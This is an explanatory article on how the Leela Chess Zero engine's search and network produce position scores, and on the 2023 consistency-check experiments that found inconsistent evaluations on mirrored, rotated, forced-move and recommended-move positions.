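# Inconsistent evaluations by Leela Chess Zero: mirrored boards, forced moves and recommended moves

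## How Leela Chess Zero scores a position

Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0) is a free, open-source chess engine that takes a position, recommends a move and gives the position a score. It plays far better than any human, so nobody can tell whether a particular score is right. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) of ETH Zurich instead tested whether the scores were consistent. They gave the engine pairs of positions that should get matching scores, such as a board and its mirror image, and measured the difference between the two scores. Most pairs got similar scores. A small share got widely different ones, and in rare cases the scores favoured one player on the first board and the opponent on its equivalent.

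The score comes from a neural network and a search working together, and either could be the source of a disagreement.

### Origin and training

Leela is modelled on AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Gary Linscott, a developer of the rival engine Stockfish, launched Leela in January 2018 as an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. He started from Leela Zero, a Go program by Gian-Carlo Pascutto. The "Zero" means that the developers gave the program no human chess knowledge except the rules. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Unsorted docs from GitHub wiki*, nobody even taught it that having more pieces is better than having fewer.

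Leela consists of an engine, which carries out the search, and a separate file that holds the neural network. Users can swap one network for another, so a Leela score depends on the network as well as the amount of search. Fluri and colleagues used network number 807785, from a training run called T80 that began in April 2022. Networks from that run have 15 blocks of layers, and each layer scans the board with 512 small pattern detectors. Newer Leela networks use the transformer design, which is also used in language models.

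To train Leela, volunteers' computers play games of Leela against itself and send them to a central server. The server adjusts the network to better predict, for each position in those games, which moves the search preferred and who went on to win. The volunteers' computers then download the updated network and use it to play the next games. In the T80 run, the server produced a new network for roughly every 64,000 games, and by mid-2025 Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself.

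The two predictions, which are the network's main outputs, are called the policy and the value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, based on how promising the move looks before any search. The value estimates the game's result. A third output, added in April 2020, estimates how many moves remain in the game (Leela Chess Zero, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, 2023). The policy is very strong even on its own. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports that one of Leela's newer networks reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without search.

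The network learns to estimate a position's value from the results of Leela's own games, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. Some training runs, such as T52, blend the result with the search's estimate at the time. Either way, the training targets come from strong but imperfect play, so they may differ from the position's value under perfect play.

### One search, step by step

The network's initial evaluation of a position can miss things, such as a capture three moves ahead. Leela therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to explore possible continuations, and evaluates each with the network. The name comes from older programs that judged a position by playing random games from it to the end. Leela uses the network's estimate of the result instead.

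The search builds a tree. At its root is the position on the board, each branch is a legal move, and each search node is a position that the search has added. For every node the engine keeps a count of visits, N, and an average evaluation, Q. For every move it also keeps P, the probability from the policy. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* lays out the cycle that the engine then repeats, hundreds or millions of times:

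1. Select a line. Starting at the root, the engine follows one move after another down the tree until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. Expand the tree by adding that position as a new node.
3. Evaluate the new position with the network, which returns a value and a policy. If the game is over there, by checkmate or a draw, the engine uses the actual result.
4. Back the value up. The engine averages the new value into the Q of every position along the line, reversing the sign at each step because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

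Selection needs a rule, since always following the best-looking move would leave the others unexamined. At each node the engine follows the move with the highest sum Q + U, where

U = c × P × √(visits to the parent) / (1 + N)

and c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. U is large for a move that the policy likes and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as visits to that move pile up.

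The Leela Chess Zero wiki gives the engine's figures for the opening position after about 830 visits. Advancing the king's pawn two squares (e4) has the most visits, 128, and an average of 0.058, almost the same as the network's initial evaluation of 0.056. The weakening pawn move g4 has had only 11 visits, and its average has fallen to -0.088 from an initial evaluation of -0.065. Yet the sums Q + U for all twenty legal moves lie between 0.100 and 0.115, because the rule has given good moves more visits, which reduces their bonus, while bad moves still have most of theirs.

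The highest sum in that output belongs to a poor knight move to the edge of the board, which has had 14 visits. The search would visit that move next, but the engine would not play it. When the search stops, the engine plays the move with the most visits, which here is e4. A Leela developer who posts as crem explained this rule in the forum thread *Lc0 Evaluation Explanation* (2019).

A small made-up tree shows what the averaging does. White is to move and has two legal moves, X and Y, which the policy gives 60% and 40%. Black has two replies to X, which the policy also gives 60% and 40%. In this example, c is 1 and a move without visits counts as a draw (Q = 0), as in AlphaZero; Leela uses a slightly different rule. The network scores every position after Y at 0.10. All numbers in the table are from White's side.

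| Evaluation | Line followed | Network's value | Average for X | Average for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the root itself | 0.10 | | |
| 2 | X | 0.30 | 0.30 | |
| 3 | X, first reply | 0.20 | 0.25 | |
| 4 | Y | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 | X, second reply | -0.80 | -0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | Y and a reply | 0.10 | -0.10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | Y and a reply | 0.10 | -0.10 | 0.10 |
| 8 | Y and a reply | 0.10 | -0.10 | 0.10 |

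At the fourth evaluation, X still looks better than Y, but the search visits Y because Y has the larger sum. The sum for X is 0.25 + 0.6 × √3 / 3, about 0.60, while the sum for Y is 0 + 0.4 × √3, about 0.69. At the fifth evaluation, the search reaches Black's second reply and finds that X is a mistake.

The average for X then drops to -0.10. If the network's evaluation of the second reply is correct, Black will play that reply and X is worth -0.80, so -0.10 is much too high. The average still includes the network's high first estimate of X and the value of the reply that Black has no reason to play. An engine like Stockfish, which passes the value of the best reply up the tree, would score X at -0.80 as soon as it had evaluated both replies. Leela's average approaches that value gradually, because further visits to X go mostly to the stronger reply. The early values stay in the average but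 count for less as the visits add up.

The amount of search can also change the move. After six evaluations, X has three visits and Y has two, so the engine would play X even though the refutation of X is already in its tree. After eight, Y leads by four visits to three. The Leela Chess Zero documentation has a page on the engine's tendency to miss "relatively shallow tactics", and this kind of delay is one way it can miss them.

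Fluri and colleagues define the evaluation of a position as the evaluation of the best move in it. Here that move is Y, so the position scores 0.10. They do not use the average over the whole tree, root included, which is 0.025 after eight evaluations.

### From expected result to chance of winning

That score is q, an estimate of the expected result for the player to move. It runs from -1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Most chess programs display scores in pawns instead, and the Leela Chess Zero wiki gives the conversion that the engine used in 2019. A q of 0.2 equalled an advantage of about a third of a pawn, 0.5 a little over one pawn, and 0.9 nearly seven pawns.

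A q of 0 may mean either that a draw is certain or that both players have even chances in a wild position. AlphaZero and the early Leela networks did not distinguish these cases, because they produced only a single number and counted a draw as half a win. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that all Leela networks since July 2019 estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. The same post compares two drawn games from a 2020 match against Stockfish. In game 71 Leela's estimates pointed to a dead draw from early on, while in game 53 the estimated chance of a draw stayed below one half until move 50.

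Write w for the chance that the player to move wins, d for the chance of a draw and l for the chance of a loss. A win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss -1, so the expected result is

q = w - l

and since one of the three must happen,

w + d + l = 1.

The first equation gives l = w - q. Putting that into the second gives 2w + d - q = 1, and so

w = (q + 1 - d) / 2.

If q = 0.2 and d = 0.6, then w = (0.2 + 1 - 0.6) / 2 = 0.3, so the player to move has a 30% chance of winning, a 60% chance of drawing and a 10% chance of losing. With the same q and no chance of a draw, the chance of winning would be 60%. The formula also fits the sample output in the Leela post, which lists 395 wins, 324 draws and 281 losses per thousand. There, q = 0.395 - 0.281 = 0.114 and d = 0.324, so w = (0.114 + 1 - 0.324) / 2 = 0.395.

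Leela scores each position from the point of view of the player to move, so a position worth 0.2 to White, with White to move, should be worth -0.2 to Black once White has played the best move. Anyone comparing the two scores has to reverse one sign first. If d stays the same, a gap of 0.2 in q is a gap of only 0.1 in the chance of winning. This matters when reading the 2023 results, because Fluri and colleagues count failures by gaps in q but describe individual examples in chances of winning.

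### What the network receives

The network receives more than the arrangement of pieces on the board, because a player's options also depend on earlier moves. A king that has moved and come back may no longer castle, and a position that occurs for the third time allows a draw.

In the classic format, Leela's input is a stack of 112 grids, each 8 by 8 like the board. Mathiot, Goudet and Cazenave describe them in *Optimized Kernels in MobileNet Architectures for Computer Chess*. Six grids mark the pieces of the player to move, one for each type of piece, and six mark the opponent's. A thirteenth records whether the position has occurred before. Each of the seven preceding positions also has its own thirteen grids, which brings the total to 104. The last eight grids record castling rights and other information about the state of the game.

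The Leela Chess Zero option list confirms that the network uses seven previous positions along with the current one. According to the same list, when someone sets up a position by hand, the engine makes up the missing history by default. The primer from Leela Chess Zero lists castling rights and the side to move among AlphaZero's inputs and notes that Leela largely follows that format.

The primer does not specify the board's orientation. Balaz (2020), in *Input planes for neural network*, asked about this on the Leela forum, and other members answered that the network always receives the position as if from White's side. When Black is to move, the engine first mirrors the board and swaps the colours, so the network has to learn only one direction of play. However, one of the last eight grids still marks whether Black is to move. *encoding_simple.py*, an independent program that rebuilds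 this input, puts that grid directly after the four for castling. Leela also supports other input formats. The forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960* mentions one that aims to give trivially equivalent positions the same input.

### Why nobody can grade a single score

It is easy to test Leela's strength by having it play games. In one final of Chess.com's championship for engines, Leela played 480 blitz games against Stockfish, winning 38, drawing 308 and losing 134. These results clearly show that Stockfish was stronger under those conditions, but they don't show which of the thousands of scores behind Leela's moves were wrong.

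The result of one game is weak evidence of whether a score was accurate. If Leela gives a position q = 0.2 and d = 0.6, it gives some probability to a win, a draw and a loss. Collecting thousands of positions with that score and checking whether their results average 0.2 would be a good test of the scores as a group, but the average could hide a large error on any one position.

Even a strong human cannot reliably check Leela's judgment of a position, because when a grandmaster and Leela disagree, the grandmaster is more likely to be mistaken. Fluri and colleagues start from the point that people can see who won a game but cannot establish the right answer for an individual decision by a program that plays better than they do.

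Another engine is a more serious candidate, but not a reliable one. In game 53 of that 2020 match, Stockfish scored the position as exactly equal from move 22 onward, while Leela's figures gave both sides real winning chances for nearly thirty more moves. The game ended in a draw, as Stockfish's score suggested, though Leela's figures also allowed for one. In a 2024 game, Stockfish, the stronger engine, wrongly showed an advantage of more than five pawns for over a hundred moves, while Leela held a draw behind a blockade that Stockfish could not break.

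Exact answers exist for the simplest positions. *Road to Perfection* (2022) measures Leela against endgame tablebases, which are databases that hold the result under perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. Fluri and colleagues chose positions with at least eight pieces, which the tablebases don't cover, so they looked for pairs of scores that had to match. If two such scores are far apart, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

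## How the 2023 experiments were set up

Fluri and colleagues generalized the idea of matching scores into a rule for testing a model whose answers nobody can grade. Suppose a relation P holds between some inputs and guarantees a relation Q between their true answers. If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong.

Write f for the model and x₁, x₂ and so on for the inputs. The model is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

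P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

In chess, P might be the statement that x₂ is the mirror image of x₁, and Q the statement that the two evaluations are equal.

If two evaluations that should agree differ by D, at least one is off by D/2 or more, though the violation alone doesn't show which. Suppose Leela gives 0.5 to one position and 0.1 to its mirror image. If the true value is 0.3, both evaluations are off by 0.2. If it is anything else, one of them is off by more than 0.2.

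Q can also be an inequality. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. Argentina can't be less likely to survive the group stage than to win the whole tournament, so a forecast of 40% for the group stage would show that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct probabilities.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, and they use it when they don't know what a program should output. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1,234 to ten decimal places can still look for errors in a program that computes it. The sine of x always equals the sine of π - x, so the tester can run the program on both and compare the results. Before 2023, researchers had tested machine-learning models for consistency mostly on tasks where they knew the right answers. In Go,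 some had found errors by comparing boards that a human or a stronger program judged equivalent. Fluri and colleagues wanted a test that didn't require a better player.

### No false alarms, but many missed errors

Fluri and colleagues mainly used relations that hold without exception, so that every violation would be a real error, and accepted that they would miss many other errors. A looser rule, such as that a player with an extra queen should have a high score, would catch more errors but would also flag positions in which the other side has a forced checkmate. Someone would then have to separate the real errors from the false alarms, and the researchers suggest that human reviewers could do this in future work.

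The strict approach can miss many errors. An engine that scored every position as 0 would pass all the chess checks, but its scores would be worthless. Leela could also pass the mirror check while misjudging a position and its mirror image by the same amount. Although a single violation proves an error, a low violation rate is therefore only weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

The recommended-move check fits the framework slightly less well than the others, because the error can be in Leela's recommendation instead of its scores. If the recommended move is the best one, playing it leaves the value of the position unchanged. If the move is a mistake, the true values before and after it may differ, and Leela's scores could both be right, but recommending the move was still an error.

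### The four checks

| Check | Second position in the pair | The two evaluations should be | Positions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | The same board, rotated or reflected | Equal | 200,000 random positions without pawns |
| Position mirroring | Each side has the other's pieces on the reflected board, and the other player is to move | Equal | 400,000 from master games |
| Forced move | The position after the only legal move | Equal after reversing one sign | 400,000 from master games |
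| Recommended move | The position after the engine's preferred move | Equal after reversing one sign | 400,000 from master games |

All four relations are simple enough for an amateur to verify, so the authors considered chess a perfect application. Position mirroring works for any position, but board transformations work only for positions without pawns, because pawns move in only one direction, and without castling rights, because castling depends on the original squares of the king and rook.

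A square board can be rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or reflected across its horizontal axis, its vertical axis or either diagonal. Fluri and colleagues applied all seven transformations to each random position and recorded the largest difference in evaluation, so one bad score is enough for a violation. The other three checks each compare only two scores, which explains part of any gap between their violation rates and the rate for board transformations.

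The code for the experiments, which luk-s published as *rl-testing-experiments*, uses a single program for the forced-move and recommended-move checks. When a position has only one legal move, that move is also the one the engine recommends. Unlike other recommended moves, a forced move can't be a mistake, so a violation in the forced-move check always means that a score is wrong.

### The positions

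Three of the checks used positions from Caissabase, a database of master-level games. Fluri and colleagues wanted middlegames, because players have already studied openings and endgames heavily and partly solved them. There is no agreed definition of the middlegame, so the authors combined elements of several. A position qualified if

- it came after move 15;
- it had at least ten pieces, counting kings and pawns;
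- at least six of those pieces were queens, rooks, bishops or knights; and
- it had at least one queen, or else at least seven rooks, bishops and knights.

A position with four rooks, two bishops and no queens would fail the last condition, however many pawns it had.

The forced-move check also required that the player to move had only one legal move. Most middlegame positions offer dozens, and those with only one usually have the king in check. These 400,000 positions are therefore not typical middlegames, even though they come from real games.

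Master games rarely reach a position that has several pieces on each side but no pawns. For the board transformation check, the researchers instead placed pieces at random, giving both players the same set of four. Each set had a king and three other pieces, such as two rooks and a knight.

These positions can be unbalanced even though the material is equal. With the pieces on random squares, one player may be able to win a queen or give checkmate at once. Leela learned from its own games, which would seldom contain similar positions. This may also have raised the violation rate for board transformations, so that rate can't be taken as the one to expect in ordinary games.

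### Engine settings and cost

Fluri and colleagues ran Lc0 version 0.29 with network 807785. By default they allowed 400 search nodes per position, which they considered a good trade-off between speed and superhuman play.

Most of their other changes to the settings made the search deterministic, so that the same position always gets the same score. Otherwise, two scores could differ by chance alone. Leela can run several search threads at once, but the tree then depends on which thread reaches a node first, so the authors used one thread. They had the network evaluate positions one at a time instead of in batches. They also turned off prefetching, in which the engine evaluates extra positions in case the search needs them later.

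The authors say this setup slowed the engine but didn't weaken its play. The graphics processors (GPUs) that ran the network still introduced a little randomness, which the authors judged negligible.

The authors also switched off two features that affect how Leela uses its 400 nodes. With the first, Leela normally stops visiting moves that can no longer overtake the leading move before the search ends, and may finish early. Switching it off meant that weaker moves kept getting visits. The second scores a position as a draw when it occurs for the second time within the search, although the rules of chess require a third occurrence.

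The chess experiments took 73.5 GPU days on a cluster with eight NVIDIA RTX A6000 cards, or a little over nine days if all eight ran continuously. Much of that time was due to the number of searches. Each position in the three checks on master games needed two searches, and each random position needed eight, one for the original and seven for its transformations. The total was about four million searches of 400 nodes each, not counting the experiments with other search budgets. The program that luk-s published distributes positions among separate workers, each running its own copy of the engine.

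### From differences to violation rates

Under a strict reading of the framework, any difference between two scores that should be equal is a violation. But after only 400 nodes, the search has rarely settled on a precise value, and a difference of 0.001 is negligible. Fluri and colleagues therefore reported the share of positions whose evaluations differed by more than each of six thresholds: 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0.

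Suppose Leela evaluates a position at 0.30 with White to move and recommends a move. After that move, Leela evaluates the new position at -0.22 from Black's side, which is 0.22 from White's side. The two evaluations differ by 0.08, so the position counts as a violation at the 0.05 threshold but not at 0.1. A position with a difference of 0.6 would count at the first four thresholds, so the violation rates for one check at different thresholds overlap and can't be added together.

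If the estimated chance of a draw stays the same, the lowest threshold corresponds to a gap of 2.5 percentage points in win probability, which no player would care much about, and the highest to a gap of 50 points. Because evaluations lie between -1 and 1, two that differ by more than 1.0 must have opposite signs, so one favours White and the other favours Black. Evaluations that differ by less can also have opposite signs, as 0.2 and -0.2 do.

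Using q as the scale also affects which disagreements look large. On the q scale, the gap from 0 to 0.5 is larger than the gap from 0.5 to 0.9. In pawns the order is reversed. By the conversion that Leela used in 2019, going from 0 to 0.5 is worth a little over one pawn, while going from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth more than five. The q ordering makes sense if the aim is to predict results, because a player with an evaluation of 0.5 is already a clear favourite.

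### Whether Leela is superhuman at 400 nodes

The experiments are meant to show that people can find errors in a model that plays better than they do. If 400 nodes were too few for superhuman play, the inconsistencies would still exist, but a grandmaster might be able to spot the errors without a consistency check.

When the authors presented their work online, a chess player objected that the paper's search budgets might leave Leela playing at a level somewhere between a strong amateur and a grandmaster. Leela earned its reputation in tournaments, where it searches far more than 400 nodes. The player had tried one of the published examples on a home computer with a similar version of Leela. After about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds, the engine found the same winning rook move on both the original and the mirrored board. The player wondered why the authors, who had spent days of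 GPU time on the project, hadn't allowed each position a few seconds.

The authors replied that all their tests with 100 to 1,600 nodes were almost certainly well above human level. They cited estimates that a 2021 version of Leela was rated about 3000 with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000. The highest rating a human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 3000 would score about two thirds of the points against Carlsen at that peak, and one rated 3300 would score more than 90%. Some contributors to Leela had also told them that newer versions were probably superhuman with as few as 20 nodes.

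The estimates come from a 2021 blog post, *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, by a hobbyist who had once written a chess engine. Engines rarely play rated games against people, so the hobbyist used an older engine, Fruit, to link the engines' ratings to the human scale. Fruit was rated 2830 on a list calibrated with hundreds of games between computers and humans. The hobbyist cut Fruit's thinking time to compensate for a faster computer, then ran more than 110,000 games between engines with various limits on their search.

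This is an indirect way to measure strength against humans, and an error in Fruit's rating would shift all the other ratings. At 100 nodes, the margin over Carlsen's record is only about 120 points. But the 2023 experiments used four times as many nodes by default, and a network from a newer training run.

After talking with one of the authors in private, the player conceded that Leela was almost certainly superhuman with hundreds of nodes, but did not concede this for a single node, where the engine relies on its network with no real search. The blog post puts Leela's one-node rating above 2200, which is enough to trouble a human master but far below the best players. Jenner and colleagues give a higher figure for a newer network, but it is a Lichess rating, and those tend to be higher than official ones. The 2023 experiments with one node are therefore best read as tests of the network,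 and the argument about superhuman play depends on the experiments with more nodes.

The player also suspected that random boards without pawns had inflated the violation rates for recommended moves. The authors answered that those rates came entirely from master games, and that only the board transformation check used random positions. The player's observation about 12,000 nodes remains valid, because an engine can be superhuman at 400 nodes and still correct some of its errors with a few more seconds of search.

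### Two sets of figures

The paper by Fluri and colleagues appeared on 16 June 2023, with a minor revision three days later and a larger one on 19 October. The October version added experiments on Stockfish and on Leela with a larger search budget of 3,200 nodes. A shorter workshop version covers chess and forecasting but leaves out the paper's third subject, legal decisions.

Some results for Leela also changed between June and October. With a single node, the share of recommended moves with a difference above 0.25 rose from 4.5% to 11.2%. With 400 nodes, the share with a difference above 0.1 rose only from 2.5% to 2.6%. Figures in the following sections are from October unless marked as June.

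## Rotated, reflected and colour-swapped positions

The board transformation and position mirroring checks both rely on symmetries of chess, which change how a position looks but not its result. Leela gave inconsistent scores far more often to rotated and reflected boards than to colour-swapped ones. The way the engine presents a position to its network probably explains much of this difference.

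### Eight orientations of a board

Suppose White has a king on b3 and a rook on h8, Black has only a king on b1, and it is White's move. White can checkmate by moving the rook to h1. The rook then attacks the whole first rank, and the white king guards a2, b2 and c2.

After a quarter turn clockwise, the white king stands on c7, the rook on h1 and the black king on a7. White can again give checkmate, this time by moving the rook to a1. Every move in the original position has a counterpart on the rotated board, because kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights move the same way in every direction. A quarter turn also exchanges the light and dark squares, but no rule depends on a square's colour.

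The position has eight orientations: the original, three rotations and four reflections. White can checkmate in one move in each, so a perfect engine would give all eight a score of 1.

Pawns break most of these symmetries. Take a position in which White has a king on h3 and a pawn on a7, Black has a king on c5, and White is to move. The pawn becomes a queen on the next move, and White wins. In other orientations the pawn lands elsewhere:

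| Orientation | Pawn's square | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | a7 | White promotes and wins |
| Reflected left to right | h7 | White promotes and wins |
| Reflected top to bottom | a2 | Black's king catches the pawn, and the game is a draw |
| Half turn | h2 | Black's king catches the pawn, and the game is a draw |
| Quarter turns and diagonal reflections | g8, b1, g1 or b8 | Impossible, since a pawn can't stand on the first or last rank |

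Only the left-to-right reflection keeps the value of a position, and only if neither side has a castling right. If White's king is on e1 and the rook on h1, the reflection puts them on d1 and a1, and a king on d1 can't castle in standard chess. The other six transformations also move the king to a square where it can't castle, so a position with a castling right has no equivalent orientation.

### One position and its mirror image

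Position mirroring avoids the problem by reflecting the board from top to bottom and swapping the colours. The reflection alone would make White's pawns face the wrong way, but the swap corrects this because Black's pawns move down the board. Each piece stays on its own file, so a king on e1 goes to e8 and can still castle on the same side.

The following made-up position has a pawn and a castling right, so none of the seven board transformations would work on it.

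| Original position | Mirrored position |
|---|---|
| White king on e1 | Black king on e8 |
| White rook on h1 | Black rook on h8 |
| White pawn on d5 | Black pawn on d4 |
| Black king on g7 | White king on g2 |
| Black knight on c6 | White knight on c3 |
| White may castle kingside | Black may castle kingside |
| White to move | Black to move |

White's pawn on d5 can capture the knight on c6 in the original position, and Black's pawn on d4 can make the matching capture on c3 in the mirrored one. A routine in *encoding_simple.py* applies the same steps to any position. It also moves the en passant square, where a pawn may capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares, and copies the move count used for the fifty-move draw rule.

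The player to move has the same prospects in both positions, so if White has 0.8 in the original, Black should have 0.8 in the mirrored position.

### Violation rates with 400 nodes

Fluri and colleagues found these violation rates at the default search budget:

| Difference in evaluation | Board transformations (200,000 random positions) | Position mirroring (400,000 positions from master games) |
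|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 20.2% | 0.4% |
| Above 0.1 | 6.1% | 0.07% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.09% | under 0.01% |
| Above 0.75 | 0.02% | 0% |
| Above 1.0 | under 0.01% | 0% |

For about four out of five random boards, the largest difference was at most 0.05. But about 12,000 boards had a difference above 0.1, and about 180 had one above 0.5.

Large differences were much rarer for mirrored positions. Only about 280 of the 400,000 exceeded 0.1, about 40 exceeded 0.25, and none exceeded 0.75.

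### Why the two rates are hard to compare

At the lowest threshold, the rate for board transformations is about fifty times the rate for mirroring. The two checks compare different numbers of boards and use positions from different sources, so this doesn't mean Leela is fifty times worse at handling rotations.

Each random board has seven chances to fail, which explains part of the gap, but the overall violation rate can't exceed the sum of the seven transformations' separate rates. At the 0.05 threshold, those rates must therefore average at least 20.2% / 7, or 2.9%, which is still about seven times the mirroring rate. At the 0.1 threshold, they must average at least 0.87%, about twelve times the mirroring rate.

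This assumes that each transformed board was compared with the original. If the largest difference between any two of the eight boards was used instead, there were 28 pairs, and the averages could be as low as 0.72% and 0.22%. Both are above the respective mirroring rates of 0.4% and 0.07%, so the extra comparisons can't explain the whole gap.

The positions may account for some of the rest. In a random position, a search of 400 nodes might find a decisive capture or checkmate in one orientation and miss it in another. But some random boards are so one-sided that Leela would score them close to 1 or -1 in every orientation, which would lower the violation rate. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Position mirroring also works on random boards, but Fluri and colleagues ran it only on master games, so their results don't separate the effect of the positions from that of the transformation.

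### What reaches the network

Mirroring would probably be the easier check for Leela even if the positions were the same. The engine mirrors the board and swaps the colours whenever Black is to move, so a mirrored position reaches the network almost unchanged.

The source code of lczerolens, a library for studying Leela's networks, shows how this works for the classic input format. In the position with the white king on e1, White is to move, so the grid for the mover's king has a 1 on e1 and zeros everywhere else. The grids for the mover's rook and pawn mark h1 and d5, and the grids for the opponent's king and knight mark g7 and c6.

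In the mirrored position Black is to move, so the code treats the black pieces as the mover's and flips the ranks. The black king on e8 goes back to e1, the rook on h8 to h1 and the pawn on d4 to d5. White's king and knight return to g7 and c6 as the opponent's pieces. All twelve piece grids are the same as for the original position.

The castling grids also match. Both lczerolens and *encoding_simple.py* fill them in for the player to move and the opponent, so "may castle kingside" goes in the same grid for both positions. *UniMaia* (2026), which describes a chess model built on Leela's networks, instead lists the grids as White's and Black's rights.

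The engine's board flip doesn't help with rotated positions. In the checkmate example, White is still to move after the quarter turn, so the engine doesn't flip the board. The mark for White's king moves from b3 to c7, and the marks for the other two pieces also move.

| Part of the input | After position mirroring | After a rotation or reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces on the board | Same | Different |
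| Earlier positions | Same, if they are mirrored too | Different, unless left blank |
| Castling rights | Same | Same, since there are none |
| Moves since the last capture or pawn move | Same | Same |
| Colour of the player to move | Different | Same |

The network's small pattern detectors slide across the board, so one detector can recognize the same arrangement of pieces in different places. But a detector that has learned to recognize a rook to the left of a king won't automatically recognize a rook above a king. The network has to learn that arrangement separately, and its training doesn't require both arrangements to lead to the same score.

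The network receives almost the same input for a position and its mirror image, so it will probably misjudge both by almost the same amount. The mirroring check would therefore miss most of its errors.

### What still differs in a mirrored position

A mirrored position would always get the same score as the original if the two inputs were identical and the search behaved identically. The few violations must therefore come from a difference in the inputs, the search, or both.

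The most obvious candidate is the colour marker, a grid filled with ones when Black is to move and zeros when White is. It makes up 64 of the 7,168 numbers in the classic input, or less than 1%. The rules of chess give no reason to use it, but the network might have learned to do so in training. Leela's evaluation of the opening position slightly favours White, who moves first. A network that associates White with better results could also slightly favour White in positions where the colour is irrelevant. This is an inference, since Fluri and colleagues didn't test the effect of the marker.

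A small effect on the network's scores could grow during the search. The marker has the opposite value at every node in the mirrored tree, so each of the 400 evaluations could be slightly different. The search often chooses between moves whose sums Q + U are almost equal, as in the opening position. A tiny change in one score can therefore send the next visit to a different move, and the two searches may then explore different positions. Usually their averages would still agree, but occasionally one search might find an important reply that the other hadn't reached.

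Move history is a less likely cause. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) explains that all eight boards in the network's input are shown from the same player's side. If a game leads to a position, the mirrored game leads to the mirrored position with the same eight boards. When there are no earlier moves, software can leave the missing boards blank or fill them with copies of the current one (lczerolens supports both), and either method treats a position and its mirror image alike. History would cause a mismatch only if someone supplied the earlier moves for one position and not the other.

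The order in which Leela considers moves could also matter when two moves are tied. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Leela stores the board as the mover's pieces and the opponent's pieces, with a flag for whether the colours have been swapped. It therefore probably lists the moves of a mirrored position in the same order and breaks ties the same way. On a rotated board, the matching moves start from different squares, so their order could change. This may add to the higher rate for board transformations.

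Graphics processors also introduce slight randomness, which Fluri and colleagues considered negligible. They ran the network with 16-bit numbers, which are faster to compute with but less precise than the usual 32-bit ones. The rounding errors are tiny, but they could change the choice between two nearly equal moves, as the colour marker could.

Stockfish's results are some evidence that the input to Leela's network doesn't fully explain Leela's low rate of violations. Stockfish failed the mirroring check far more often than Leela, although its scores are on a somewhat different scale. It uses a small, fast kind of network called an NNUE. Jahn explains in *Devlog of Leorik*, a forum thread about another engine with such a network, that even the most basic NNUE arranges the pieces from each player's own side. If Stockfish's network does the same, it should give a mirrored position the same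 score before any search. Most of Stockfish's violations would then have to come from its search, so Leela's search may also contribute to its low rate.

Reflecting boards left to right would be a good test of these explanations. In positions from master games where neither side can castle, the reflection changes the network's input but not the value of the position, and each position needs only one comparison. A violation rate close to 0.4% would suggest that the random positions and extra comparisons were mainly responsible for the high rate in the board transformation check. A much higher rate would suggest that the changed input was a cause. Fluri and colleagues did not include this check.

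### Input formats that remove the differences

Leela's developers have a more direct remedy, an input format that lets the engine flip and rotate the board before the network receives it. The engine has supported this format since version 0.25, which Lc0 (2020) announced in May of that year. The release notes quoted in *Lc0 soon to support chess960* describe this "canonical" format as an extension of one for Chess960, a form of chess in which the back-rank pieces start in a random order.

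A canonical format needs a rule that picks one orientation from each group of equivalent ones. For pawnless positions, a simple rule would be to rotate or reflect the board until the mover's king is in the triangle with corners a1, d1 and d4. This triangle has ten squares, and a king on any of the 64 squares can be moved into it this way.

In the checkmate example, the rule would reflect the board across the diagonal from a1 to h8. The white king would go from b3 to c2 and the black king from b1 to a2, while the rook stayed on h8. The other seven orientations would lead to the same arrangement. If the king ends up on the diagonal, the reflection doesn't move it, so the rule needs another piece to choose between the two orientations. This rule is only an illustration, and Leela's actual rule may differ.

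For positions with pawns but no castling rights, the engine could choose between only two orientations. For positions with castling rights, it would have to leave the board unchanged.

A fully canonical format would also have to remove the colour marker. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network that receives the mover's pieces, the opponent's pieces and the recent moves, but no colour marker. If their histories match, a position and its mirror image should give that network identical inputs. Rotating a pawnless board would still change the input, however, because its input format doesn't fix an orientation for such boards.

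With a canonical format, Leela should pass nearly all the board transformation checks, because the network would return the same score for all eight boards. Any remaining differences would come from the search. The format would also let the network apply what it learns in one orientation to all of them. But the shared score could still be wrong, and this check would be much less useful for finding such errors.

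### Did the 2023 network use one?

The available descriptions of network 807785, including Lc0's summary of the T80 training run, don't give its input format. Mathiot and colleagues used the classic format for networks they trained on T80 games, which suggests but doesn't prove that the original networks used it too.

The type of network doesn't determine whether the input includes a colour marker either, since two descriptions of Leela's transformers differ. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) lists the inputs of the project's newer transformer networks without mentioning one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) includes a grid for the side to move in its list of inputs for a Leela transformer.

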